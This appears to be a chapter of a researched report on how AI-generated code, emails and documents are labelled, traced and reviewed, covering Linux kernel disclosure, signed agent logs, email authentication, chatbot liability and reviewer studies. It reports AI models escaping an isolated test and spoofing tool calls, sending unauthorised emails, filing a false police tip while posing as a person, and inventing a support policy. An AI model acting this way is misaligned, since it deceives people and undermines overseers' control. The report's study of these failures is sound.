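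Disclosure has been harder for the Linux kernel project. An earlier version of *AI Coding Assistants*, for Linux 7.1, also asked for an Assisted-by line naming the tool and the model. In July 2026 the developer Jeff Layton proposed dropping the line. Layton argued that not everyone followed the rule, that the line gave free advertising to companies that sell large language models (LLMs), and that it was unclear why the project wanted the information (quoted in Pinchart, 2026, in the mailing-list thread *Documentation: remove the requirement for LLM attribution*). Another developer, Lorenzo Stoakes, answered that people break every rule sometimes. Stoakes argued that the label makes it easier for reviewers to discuss AI use with contributors, who can take offence at being asked about it. Stoakes added that incomplete data about which patches cause bugs is still of some use. Greg Kroah-Hartman,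 a senior maintainer quoted by Stoakes (2026) in the same thread, wanted to get people to follow the rule.

Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants* circulated a compromise that would have shortened the label to "Assisted-by: LLM", and mentioned that at least one maintainer was removing the labels before accepting patches. Another developer asked how much help should count, contrasting a patch an LLM writes in one go with one the submitter has carefully reviewed. Both would get the same label, but that difference probably matters more to a reviewer deciding how closely to read than whether the submitter used AI.

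By October the case for the label had weakened further. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that only about 10% of the 18,533 commits in the coming release had the label, although developers believed AI use was much wider. If the real share had been 40%, a third of the commits without a label would have involved AI. Kroah-Hartman now supported removing it, and the current documentation no longer has the section on the label.

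Torvalds, who created Linux and still leads it, rejected the idea of restricting tools, arguing that developers should understand their code and that one might as well forbid compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions. The comparison is imperfect because a compiler normally gives the same output for the same input, and countless other users test it, while an agent may handle the same request differently each time. If the developer understands the result, as Torvalds requires, it matters much less which tool produced it. But a reader of the finished commit cannot tell whether the developer understood it.

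The Linux kernel has dropped its label for AI-assisted commits, but under its *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*, contributors are still expected to disclose which tools and prompts they used and which parts of the work are affected. Maintainers may reject without detailed review any work that the submitter cannot defend. According to a report quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a critical blog post, developers agreed that the disclosure could go in the cover letter, the message that introduces a set of patches to reviewers. Cover letters don't normally become part of the Git history, so an engineer who inspects the code years later may not know that an agent helped, even though the reviewers did. LPAR objects that it will be hard to tell whether AI-generated code introduced a defect. That is a real loss, though so many commits were unlabelled that the old history could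 not have settled the question either.

*Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (Posch, 2026) says that most open-source projects have banned or heavily restricted contributions from LLMs, but gives no count.

### What the agents do by default

Many developers never change their tools' settings, so the record also depends on the vendors' defaults. *AgenTag* (Ghaleb, 2026) describes how five agents identified themselves in GitHub pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025. The table combines this with later information from GitHub, the CPython thread and the blog post *AgenTag and Open-World Agent Attribution*.

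| Agent | How it appears in the record |
|---|---|
| Copilot cloud agent | As author, with the person who set the task as co-author; signed |
| Devin | Opens pull requests from its own bot account |
| Cursor | As committer, in 92.5% of its pull requests |
| Claude Code | As co-author, under the developer's account; the web version makes Claude the author unless told otherwise |
| Codex, command-line version | As co-author since February 2026; users can change the line or turn it off |

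It's FOSS reports that in April 2026 Microsoft changed a default in its code editor, VS Code, without a release note. The editor then named Copilot as co-author of every commit that involved any AI, even if the AI had only completed a line as the developer typed. After complaints, Microsoft said it would ask for users' consent before adding the credit. A Copilot co-author line from that period may therefore mean that an agent wrote the whole change or that Copilot suggested a few words.

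### Recovering authorship without labels

If labels are missing or unreliable, the agent's style may still identify it. Ghaleb tested this on 33,580 pull requests from the five agents, first deleting everything that explicitly identified the agent, including co-author lines, links to the vendor's site and the agent's name. A language model then turned the remaining text into lists of numbers, and Ghaleb trained a second model to place pull requests by the same agent close together. The system attributes a new pull request to the agent whose average position is nearest.

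Ghaleb reports F1 scores, which combine how often the system is right when it names an agent with the share of that agent's pull requests it finds. A perfect score is 1. On a sample in which no agent dominated, the system scored 0.89 using the pull request's title, description and commit messages, 0.83 using only the title and description, and 0.59 using only the changed code. The score for code alone is well above chance with five candidates but too low to justify accusing anyone. Three other ways of representing the code did no better.

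Agents differ mainly in how they describe their work. Copilot began 97% of its pull requests with a commit called "Initial plan". The median commit message was 35 characters long for Codex and 231 for Claude Code. These habits are easy to change. According to the blog post, a team's written instructions for commit messages would shift an agent's style, and somebody who wanted to hide an agent's involvement could change it deliberately.

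Some agents were also much harder to recognise than others. Deleting the labels lowered the text-based score for Claude Code from 0.72 to 0.45, perhaps partly because the data included only 458 of its pull requests. When Ghaleb trained the system on earlier pull requests and tested it on later ones, the score for Devin fell to 0.71. All the data are from before August 2025, and the agents have changed a great deal since then.

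*Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (2026), an earlier study of the same five agents, reported an F1 of 97.2% using 41 features, such as commit patterns and code structure. Ghaleb warns that labels can leak into features of this kind. For example, a co-author line turns a one-line commit message into a multi-line one. Removing these lines lowered Devin's share of multi-line messages from 84% to 28%.

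Maintainers usually just want to know whether an agent was involved at all. Ghaleb's system scored 0.89 on that question, or 0.85 from the title and description alone. If a project received 1,000 pull requests, 200 of them from agents, a detector that was right 89% of the time about both kinds would flag 178 correctly and 88 wrongly. A third of the flagged pull requests would therefore be from people. The true error rate is uncertain, because at least 5% of the supposedly human pull requests in the data included a disclosure of help from an agent. Even a correct result would show only who wrote the change, not how much of it a person had read.

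### Keeping a record of the agent's work

Kainan and Hershman want organisations to keep a coding agent's session, because once it ends there is no author to question. They propose attaching software to the agent that logs the prompts, the tool calls and their results, and the agent's replies. After the commit is made, the software writes and signs a statement that names the commit, the models and tools, and the person accountable. The statement also includes a hash of each log, so that later changes to the logs can be detected.

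Before the code is merged or goes live, a separate program, the gate, fetches the statement and compares it with the organisation's rules. A rule might require that the agent used only approved models or that a person reviewed the change. If the statement is missing or a log doesn't match its hash, the gate blocks the change. This is the main difference from Copilot's log link, which a reviewer can ignore. GitHub counts a required check that reports "skipped" as satisfied, so Kainan and Hershman say the evidence check must report a failure instead.

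The statement has separate fields for the owner and the reviewers, and only the owner field is mandatory. In two of the worked examples, an invented employee called Ada owns the same commit. In one, she reviewed the agent's work. In the other, the agent worked alone in sessions nobody watched, and the reviewer field is absent. Ordinary Git fields would not show that difference. Even with the statement, a hurried reader could see Ada's name beside a valid signature and assume that she had checked the code. When she is listed as a reviewer, the field records a claim that she reviewed the work, but not how well she did so.

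The record also lacks any session that the software did not capture. Kainan and Hershman want the logs and the signing key kept where the agent cannot reach them. They cite an investigation of a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models escaped an isolated test and broke into systems at the AI company Hugging Face. The investigators found spoofed tool calls in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated.

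Few people will have time to read all these logs. Kainan and Hershman suggest that another AI model could read them, check whether the agent kept to its task and the company's policies, and flag doubtful cases for a person to review. The person would see only the flagged cases, so someone would have to measure how often the model misses a problem. The paper describes the components but does not report on their use. JFrog sells the kind of software registry that would store the evidence.

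The proposal looks more convincing as a way to investigate problems after the fact. If a tool turns out to be compromised, an organisation could search the records for every session that used it and find the commits those sessions affected, even if nobody had read the logs when the code was merged.

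## Emails and tickets sent from an organisation's accounts

A commit has a field for its author, but an email's From line names a mailbox, which several people and programs may share. Email providers check which organisation's domain a message came from, but not who in the organisation wrote it.

Suppose the invoice agent that vouched for the bathroom heater wrote from invoices@heaters.example. When the message arrives, the customer's email provider runs three checks.

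1. **SPF (Sender Policy Framework).** The company publishes a list of the servers that may send mail for its domain. The list is in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's public directory of domains. The provider looks it up and finds the sending server there, so the message passes.
2. **DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail).** On the way out, the company's mail server signed the text and the main headers with the domain's private key. The provider fetches the public key from DNS, and the signature fits.
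3. **DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance).** The first two checks can pass for a domain the customer never sees. SPF tests a return address that the servers exchange in the background, and a DKIM signature may belong to any domain whose key the signer holds. A fraudster with a domain of their own can pass both and still put a bank's address in the From line. DMARC therefore requires at least one of the two to pass for the domain in the From line. Here both do.

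The customer's email provider would get the same results from its checks if a thief with the mailbox password had written the email, because the company's server signs every email sent from its mailboxes. The signature covers the From line, so the provider can tell that nobody changed the sender's address from "invoices" to "safety" in transit, but not what the company allows the invoices mailbox to be used for.

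DMARC also lets the company ask other email providers to reject messages that fail its checks and to send the company reports. EmailKarma's *Preparing Your DMARC Records for DMARCbis* describes the benefits as protection from spoofing and being able to see who is sending email on the organisation's behalf. The routine reports count messages by sending server, so they might reveal a marketing firm the company had forgotten it hired. But if an agent uses the same server as the staff, the reports count its messages together with theirs.

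The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, published a new version of DMARC on 20 May 2026. According to *IETF Publishes Updated DMARC Specification* (2026), it adds a policy for subdomains that don't exist and drops several little-used settings. These changes are sensible for fighting forgery, but they don't affect the heater email, which is genuine.

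An agent may also send mail that nobody asked for. According to Upstox, Anthropic has acknowledged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 sent unauthorised emails in internal pilots. Such a message would pass all three checks if it were sent from an ordinary company mailbox.

### The support email from "Sam"

In April 2025, users of the coding tool Cursor were being logged out whenever they switched computers. One of them wrote to customer support and quickly received an answer from "Sam", who said that Cursor was "designed to work with one device per subscription as a core security feature". *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) reports that "Sam" was an AI support bot and had invented the policy.

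The user received a reply to their own support request, with a human first name, Sam, and a confident explanation. *Company apologizes after AI support agent invents policy that causes user uproar* (2025) reports that the user did not suspect Sam was a machine. When the user described the exchange on Reddit, others took it as official confirmation of a new policy. The explanation also fitted the fact that Cursor was logging people out. Some users reported cancelling their subscriptions before Michael Truell, a Cursor cofounder, wrote that the answer was incorrect and that the company was investigating a bug.

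Cassie Kozyrkov, formerly Google's chief decision scientist, criticised Cursor for not telling users that Sam was a bot. A label would have made users more cautious, but they still would not have known whether the policy existed. A reader could check KPMG's claims with UBS, but only Cursor could confirm its login rules, so a customer who doubted Sam had to ask Cursor again.

### How a ticket gains standing

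Organisations also give authority to text they receive. Many log incoming complaints, faults and requests in a tracker, a shared database where each item is a ticket with a number, a priority and an owner. Suppose a customer writes to a shop about its app, and agents handle some of the steps that follow.

| Step | What the text is now |
|---|---|
| Customer's email | "I think your March update wiped my saved addresses" |
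| Triage agent opens a ticket | "#4127: March update deletes saved addresses. Priority: high. Owner: app team" |
| Engineer's status note | "Working on the address deletion bug (#4127)" |
| Coding agent's commit | "Fix deletion of saved addresses (#4127)" |
| Release notes | "Fixed a bug that deleted saved addresses" |

The customer may have signed in to a second account. The triage agent dropped "I think" to shorten the title, as people also do, and from then on everyone read a guess as a finding. The ticket has a number because the tracker received something, and an owner because someone has to deal with it. It can have both without anybody having reproduced the fault. But the number makes the ticket easy to cite, so the commit and the status note look as if they rest on evidence.

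An engineer who reads a ticket about a deletion bug might wonder whether the bug exists, but a coding agent assigned the ticket has been told to fix the bug and may well change working code to comply. If another agent splits a customer's email about the bug into three tickets, a manager who counts tickets will see three reports of the problem.

Text sent by outsiders doesn't always reach the people who could act on it. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where Philadelphia police collect tips about open homicide cases, and indicated that it might have information about one of the murders. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model's task was to think up example tasks for randomly selected webpages and carry them out. The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on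 7 October, 81 days later. They then found that it had been marked as spam in the site's records and had never reached an investigator.

*AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026) reports that the model posed as a person with knowledge of the homicide. The person or system that screened the form had only its contents to judge, and the police didn't connect the tip with Anthropic until the company told them. The tip therefore gained no credibility from its sender's name, but it could have gained a good deal from the police department's, because a detective who received it through the department's system would have had more reason to take it seriously than a stranger's note.

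Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting sensitive forms as one of four kinds of unintended action, and describes the real-world impact of the cases the company had found as minimal. That description is fair for a tip that nobody acted on. But the tip's outcome is weak evidence that intake filters work, because the police did not explain why it had ended up as spam. A tip line also can't demand proof of identity without losing witnesses who want to stay anonymous.

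### The confused deputy

A ticket can contain a request as well as a claim. Suppose the shop's customer also asks for someone else's order history. The customer has no right to see it, but the triage agent can open every account. If the agent sends the history, it has used its access on behalf of someone who lacks it. Programmers call a program that does this a confused deputy.

The name "confused deputy" comes from Norm Hardy, a programmer who had worked at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler that Tymshare's users could run. It wrote debugging information to any file the user named. It also kept statistics in a protected directory, so the operators gave it permission to write there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. A user who had no right to change that file named it as the debugging output file,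 and the compiler overwrote the billing data.

The code that wrote the output was correct when its author wrote it, and Hardy did not blame it. It became wrong when the operators gave the compiler permission to write in the protected directory. The compiler then had one authority from the user and another from the operators, and no way to specify which it was using. Likewise, an agent that is harmless while it only summarises tickets can become a confused deputy once somebody lets it issue refunds.

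Tymshare first tried a command with which a program could choose between its two authorities. Some programs turned out to need more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a resource and carry permission to use it. The user would hand the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user with no right to the billing file would have none to hand over. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) recommends the same solution for AI agents and predicts that they will multiply confused deputies "at superhuman rates". (Semgrep sells security software.)

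The problem is harder with agents in one respect, because a language model reads its operator's instructions and the customer's email as one stretch of text and can mistake the email for instructions from the operator. Tymshare's compiler received the user's file name by a known route, separate from the name of its statistics file. The risk of a model confusing the two sources is a reason to enforce permissions outside it, as capabilities do.

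However, capabilities only limit what an agent can access, and an agent needs no special access to repeat a false statement. If the triage agent tells the customer "we have confirmed the bug", it presents the customer's guess as the company's finding. Hardy's compiler could damage a file, but nobody would have read its output as a promise from Tymshare.

### Credentials that name the agent and the person

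Many services already use a more modest tool, the delegated credential, which records that an agent is acting for a named person. Suppose an employee, Marta, signs in and authorises an agent to send emails for her. The company's login server then issues a token, a signed piece of data that identifies the agent, the person it is acting for, the operations it may perform and when the token expires. The mail service checks the token before sending anything and can log "invoice agent, for Marta". If the agent used Marta's password instead, the log would show only Marta.

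Since 2020, the IETF standard RFC 8693 has provided a token format for recording that an agent is acting on a person's behalf. It distinguishes delegation, where the token identifies both the person and the agent to the service, from impersonation, where it identifies only the person. When one agent passes a task to another, the token can list the whole chain, but the standard says that a service should base its decision only on the person and the current agent, and that earlier agents are listed only for information.

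Work on agents specifically is less advanced. In October 2025 the OpenID Foundation, which maintains a widely used login standard, published the white paper *Identity Management for Agentic AI*. It found that existing standards suit an agent working within one organisation, but leave problems open when agents work across organisations or pass tasks to other agents.

Even a finished standard of this kind would do little to help the customer with the heater. The token passes between the agent and the company's mail service, and the customer still receives an email with the same From line. Permissions also tend to describe operations, such as "send mail", but the customer needs to know whether the sender is allowed to give safety advice. Even if Marta's name appears in the log, she may not have read the email.

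### Who answers for wrong advice

If a customer loses money and sues, the sender's actual mandate matters less. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, an organisation is bound by what someone does in its name if the organisation's own conduct led the other side to reasonably believe that this person had the power to do it. The person's own claim to have that power is not enough. Cursor's sending customers' questions to Sam is conduct of this kind. The heater company gave its agent only an invoices mailbox, and a court might doubt that it was reasonable to look there for safety advice. The doctrine developed around human intermediaries, so a court would also have to decide whether software can be one.

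The best-known ruling on a chatbot's advice involved Air Canada. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot told him that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt also phoned the airline to ask about the size of the discount, and there is no evidence that the employee mentioned this restriction. Air Canada later refused the refund.

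In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation over a statement by its chatbot. The claim required that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading and made negligently, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for what its agents, servants or representatives said, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot.

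Because the tribunal treated the chatbot as website content, it did not need to decide what authority Air Canada had given the chatbot. Treating a chatbot as website content also has different implications for a company that checks its agents' work than asking what authority the company gave it.

| | Negligent misrepresentation | Apparent authority |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | Did the company take reasonable care that the statement was accurate? | Did the company make it look as if the sender could speak for it? |
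| Does careful vetting protect the company? | Yes, if the vetting was reasonable | No, though it prevents some bad promises |
| What the customer usually gets | Money to undo the loss | What the sender promised |

Moffatt could have found the correct rule by clicking the link, but the tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a company's website against another. In effect, it treated customers' trust in the airline's name as reasonable and made the airline responsible for checking.

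How far other judges will follow the Moffatt ruling is uncertain. Business Law Today points out that the tribunal is not a court. In a message to other legal scholars, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called the ruling a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis, but expected many similar cases. The later US case *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025) went the other way, but its facts were quite different. Moffatt had asked an airline about its own fares and believed the answer, whereas in *Walters* ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that a radio host had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court rejected the host's defamation claim, partly because ChatGPT came with warnings about errors and the journalist had not believed the answer.

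### When nobody notices the error

Companies that have to pay for their agents' mistakes have a reason to vet what the agents send, but the strength of that reason depends on how many mistakes lead to claims. Moffatt's claim cost Air Canada C$812.02, including interest and fees. Suppose one reply in 100 contains a mistake this expensive and every affected customer claims. Unvetted replies then cost the company about C$8 each on average, and a C$2 check covers its cost if it catches a quarter of the mistakes. If only one affected customer in 50 finds out and claims, the average cost falls to 16 cents, and the company saves money by not checking.

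Bad publicity adds to the cost of a mistake, as it did when customers cancelled their Cursor subscriptions, but that too depends on somebody noticing the mistake. Moffatt found out because the airline refused to pay. If the chatbot had wrongly said that there were no bereavement fares, Moffatt might have paid the full price and never known. A Cursor customer who believed Sam could have bought a second subscription. Customers are least likely to bring claims over mistakes in the company's favour, so liability does least to discourage those mistakes.

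Careful readers miss errors too. A tribunal member wrote and signed the Moffatt decision, which contains two arithmetic errors. The two tickets cost C$794.98 and C$845.38, a total of C$1,640.36, but the tribunal used C$1,630.36. It also added up the reduced price of the first flight as C$474.23, when its own figures come to C$464.23. Each error cost Moffatt C$10, so the damages should have been C$670.88 instead of C$650.88.

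## When human review counts as vetting

The tribunal member who wrote the *Moffatt* decision had the ticket prices in the file and the authority to correct the text, and still got two sums wrong. Competent people miss things, so an error in a document doesn't prove that nobody vetted it, and a document without errors may simply have had a good author. It is more useful to ask whether the reviewer was in a position to catch the errors that matter. That depends on four conditions:

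1. The reviewer can find the errors. This usually takes knowledge of the subject, and sometimes of one organisation or one computer system.
2. The reviewer has enough time and spends it on the check.
3. The reviewer sees the evidence, meaning the sources, data or instructions behind the content as well as the content itself.
4. The reviewer can refuse, and a refusal stops the release.

The same review can count as vetting for some errors and not for others. Suppose a pharmacist spends twenty minutes checking a hospital leaflet against the dosing guideline and can hold back the print run. The pharmacist has vetted the doses, but not the telephone number on the back, unless they rang it. The reader needs to know which errors the review covered, and a note that says only "reviewed" leaves that out.

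Agents put the most strain on reviewers' time. *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (Dorner, Bauer and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 100 developers at five companies, who typically spent about three hours a week reviewing code. Someone who reviews ten changes in three hours can spend 18 minutes on each. If agents raise the number to 60 and the hours stay the same, each change gets three minutes. However, 47% of the developers expected to spend more time on review in five years, and 23% expected to spend less.

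### A manager who skims

Suppose an agent drafts a 40-page market report and the head of department approves it after ten minutes, or 15 seconds a page. The head knows the market, could open any of the sources and may reject the report. In ten minutes they will probably notice the wrong client's name, a tactless sentence or an absurd market share. They won't notice that a believable figure doesn't appear in the source its footnote cites. KPMG's readers needed someone to check the footnotes, and an approval like this one does almost nothing to check them, though it gives some protection against embarrassment.

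The head's power to refuse may also be weaker than it looks. If the client expects the report at five o'clock and the draft arrives at ten to five, refusing to sign it means breaking a promise to the client, so many people would sign.

A reviewer who has closely read thirty reports from the same agent and found them sound can reasonably skim the next one. But the reviewer is then relying on the agent's track record, which is a poor guide once the company switches to a new model or the agent starts writing about a different market. If the company also records every approval in the same way, nobody can tell from the records which reports were read closely and which were skimmed.

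### An engineer who approves when the tests pass

Suppose a company asks a coding agent to delete accounts that nobody has used for a year. The agent takes "used" to mean "bought something with". It writes code that deletes accounts with no purchases in the past year, and a test that creates such an account and confirms that it disappears. The test passes. If the company releases the code, customers who log in every week to read old invoices will lose their accounts.

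An engineer who looks only at the test result has evidence that the code does what the agent intended, but no evidence that the agent understood the request. Comparing the test with the request would take a minute and would probably reveal the mistake. So approval after passing tests can count as vetting if the engineer knows what the tests cover and has reason to think they cover the risky part. This is easiest when people wrote the tests earlier and the change is only meant to speed up the program, because the old tests then describe the behaviour the agent had to preserve.

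Many reviewers say they draw a similar distinction. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries about pull requests written by people and by AI. They asked respondents what most often convinces them that they have checked a change enough to approve it.

| Answer | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
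| The reviewer can reason through all the critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |

Another question described a change with one part that was probably fine but that the reviewer could not verify in time. Only 19.4% of respondents would block approval of a human-written change until someone resolved the doubt, compared with 43.9% for an AI-written one. Unclear ownership was also a more common reason to pause the review of AI-written code, which is consistent with reviewers often having nobody to ask why a line is there.

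These answers describe careful reviewers, but they are what people say about themselves.

### What reviewers of AI-written code actually do

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper on the same survey, summarises a study of code repositories in which Duma and colleagues found that many AI-written pull requests receive no review. Automated agents do a substantial part of the reviewing that takes place. When people take part, they are often steering the agent instead of examining its code independently. A developer who comments "please handle empty files too" appears in the record as a participant, but may have looked at nothing else.

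*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) covers 11,429 reviews from the first seven months of 2025, by 400 GitHub reviewers who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from coding agents. Between the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews, the share that ended in approval rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the share that requested changes halved, from 11.2% to 5.6%. Comments on particular lines of code fell by 22% between the first tenth and the last tenth of the reviews.

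Yu and colleagues think habit explains the rise in approvals of agents' pull requests better than well-founded trust does. In the same repositories, approvals of human-written pull requests fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. The agents' pull requests weren't getting smaller either. The reviewers whose approvals rose most tended to be those whose comments fell most.

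The last point is weaker than it looks. The number of comments usually depends on how many problems the code has as well as how hard the reviewer looks for them, so better code would get fewer comments and more approvals from an equally careful reviewer. The vendors updated their agents during the study period, and Yu and colleagues did not measure whether the code improved. They did try to separate the effect of each reviewer's experience from that of the calendar date, and found that experience mattered much more. But half of the reviewers had 17 reviews or fewer, and a person's tenth review always comes later than their first, so the two effects are hard to separate.

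The study gives a reason not to judge a review by how long it took. The typical wait between the opening of a pull request and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, while the number of comments fell. The pull requests probably spent most of that time in a queue, so a manager who saw only the timestamps could mistake a backlog for careful review.

An organisation could check whether its reviewers have become careless by planting known faults in a few agent-written changes, without telling the reviewers which ones, and counting how many they catch. This would measure their detection rate, which surveys and approval counts don't.

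### Whether a label or a name changes the verdict

In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) tested whether people review code more carefully when told that an AI wrote it. Each of the 385 participants reviewed a set of code changes and accepted or rejected a proposed revision, which was labeled as written by a person or by an AI. The code was either simple or complex, and the revision was correct for some participants and incorrect for others. The label had no statistically supported effect on the decisions, but participants accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was complex. If that holds elsewhere, reviewers are most likely to approve errors in complex work, where other people would also find them hardest to spot.

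Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases*, gave 447 Microsoft engineers the same four pieces of code. Each piece came with a randomly assigned statement of whether its author had used AI and whether the author was at the lowest engineering grade ("Level 1") or a much higher one ("Principal"). The AI label made no detectable difference to the ratings, but engineers rated identical code about 0.15 standard deviations higher when it was attributed to a Principal, and rated its author's competence about 0.18 higher.

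Of the Microsoft engineers, 97.8% used AI to write code themselves, which may be why the AI label had little effect on them. Butler and colleagues cite an earlier experiment at a large Chinese technology company, where reviewers rated engineers who used AI as 9% less competent. Nearly all of that effect came from reviewers who hadn't adopted AI. A label may therefore matter more to the general public than to programmers, or matter less as more people use AI.

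Both experiments measured verdicts, but a careful reader and a careless one can reach the same verdict. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) measured the reading itself, using an eye tracker on 32 practitioners from 20 organisations. People had written all of the code, but some passages were labelled as the work of an invented AI tool and shown with the prompt that had supposedly produced them. Participants looked at the labelled passages for longer, by as much as 60% (15 seconds) for a complex passage of 25 lines. But their eyes moved in jumps of the same length whether or not the code was labelled, which suggests that they did not read the labelled code more closely, although some of them believed they had.

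It is hard to know whether the extra seconds helped, because Khojah and colleagues planted faults in the code but did not score how many the participants found. Encouragingly, seven of the fourteen participants who used the prompt in their review treated it at least partly as a requirement to check the code against. Being told only that an AI wrote something gives a reviewer a reason for suspicion, while seeing the prompt also gives them evidence. The engineer with the account-deletion test did not have the prompt.

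Labels can also shift preferences between two pieces of work. *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants chose between two security fixes, then learned who had supposedly written each one and chose again. Language models had written both. Because the code stayed the same, any change of mind came from the label, and the paper describes this effect as a bias toward the idea of human authorship. Reviewers can have this bias about whom to believe without reading any more of the code.

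None of these four experiments varied the name of an organisation, so they don't show directly whether a company's name makes people check less. The closest comparison is the grade in the Microsoft experiment, which also gives the reader a reason to think well of the work before looking at it. The higher grade improved the ratings but had no effect on how many comments reviewers left. If a company's name works in the same way, readers will think more highly of the same text without necessarily checking it any less. But the comment count is a crude measure of effort, partly because the researchers made at least one comment compulsory for 45% of the reviews. The engineers had also been asked to look for faults, whereas somebody who downloads a free report has not, and may rely on the name far more.

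### Polished documents

*A-SAW* (Klatt, Di Grazia and Schneider, 2026) introduced an agent that drafts architecture documents at a large industrial company. These documents describe the parts of a software system and why its designers chose them. Documents written by people averaged 58% on a scale for completeness, consistency and similar qualities, while the agent's averaged 89%. Part of that gap is due to the agent's better templates and richer background material. The agent's scores also varied much less, with a standard deviation of 3.8 points compared with 19.2 for the human-written documents. Readers at this company could once have taken a messy document as a warning to be careful, but the agent's documents all look about equally good.

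Thirteen practitioners each spent half an hour producing a document with the agent and then gave an interview. Eleven said that using such a document without human review was unacceptable. Of the other two, one distrusted documentation equally whoever wrote it, and one expected to worry less if the agent proved consistently accurate. One of the thirteen saw a danger in the output's professional look, saying that "sometimes people try to avoid the review", but nobody measured how often this happens.

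The practitioners were less strict in the session than their statements suggested. Nine accepted the agent's document largely as it stood. Several of them blamed the half-hour limit or their unfamiliarity with the feature, and one said that they would normally review every line. These are fair excuses in an experiment, but people at work also run out of time and get documents about features they don't know.

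Nine participants found or suspected at least one error. In one case, the agent had documented the wrong component. All four participants who noticed nothing lacked both knowledge of the feature and time to review. This is to be expected if vetting requires competence and time, but four people are too few to show which mattered more.

The agent produced a draft in minutes, but one participant estimated that reading, understanding and correcting it would take at least a day. Another said they used to ask whether a design would work in production, but now checked "whether the arrow is correct". Correcting small mistakes in an agent's diagrams can use up the attention that an experienced architect would otherwise give to the design, so a company could have a full record of corrections and still have an unsound system.

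Klatt built the workflow as an employee and also collected the data, so participants might have been more polite about the agent. If anything, that makes their insistence on review more convincing.

### Agents that review agents

If people lack the time to review, another agent could do it. That agent has time and can open every source, and a company can set up its systems so that nothing goes out without the agent's approval. The remaining question is whether it is competent, and in particular whether it can find the errors the first agent makes. One developer surveyed by Dorner and colleagues doubted that using AI for both jobs would work: "the AI doesn't catch the mistake because it generated it".

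Suppose the first agent checks its own draft and removes 80% of the errors, and a second agent also catches 80% of errors in general. If their blind spots are unrelated, the second agent catches 80% of the remaining errors, and 4% of the original errors survive. If they share most of their blind spots, the second agent might catch only 20% of the remaining errors, and 16% of the original errors survive. A company that measured each agent separately would expect 4% to survive and could get four times as many errors.

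Several agents can also do worse than one because each leaves the problem to the others. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility and have studied it in bystanders who fail to help in an emergency. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tests for it in teams of agents built on five of Anthropic's Claude models.

In the main experiment, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between the two goals. Sometimes a single agent did all the work. In the team version, a project manager agent divided the program into eight parts and gave each to a different coding agent.

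With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the team's programs caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. They missed 16 or 17 more of the 28 patients with sepsis in the test data. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and five points or less for the remaining two. Capability alone does not explain the difference, because when the task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points.

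Srinivasan and colleagues then added reviewers. Each coding agent had its own reviewer in one arrangement, the coding agents reviewed each other's work in another, and the project manager reviewed everything in a third. The reviewer could withhold approval until the coding agent made the requested changes. In further trials, the reviewers had explicit instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. None of these arrangements reliably closed the gap.

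The team worked best when one coding agent was the safety lead, responsible for the finished system and free to change any part of it, and the project manager wrote down the safety requirements first. The table shows how much each arrangement added to the share of sepsis cases caught, compared with the plain team and averaged over the models.

| Arrangement | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
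| Group chat for all agents | 12.5 (not statistically significant) |
| Written safety requirements | 15.2 |
| Single agent instead of a team | 24.1 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 |
| Safety lead and written requirements | 31.8 |

To find out why, the researchers had a language model read the transcripts and note whether any agent had tested the complete program on real data, noticed that it was harming patients, and tried to fix it. Teams did these things less often than the single agent. When the researchers adjusted for these three behaviours, the single agent's advantage shrank from 24.1 points to 3.9. In the news task, the same behaviours explained much less of the gap.

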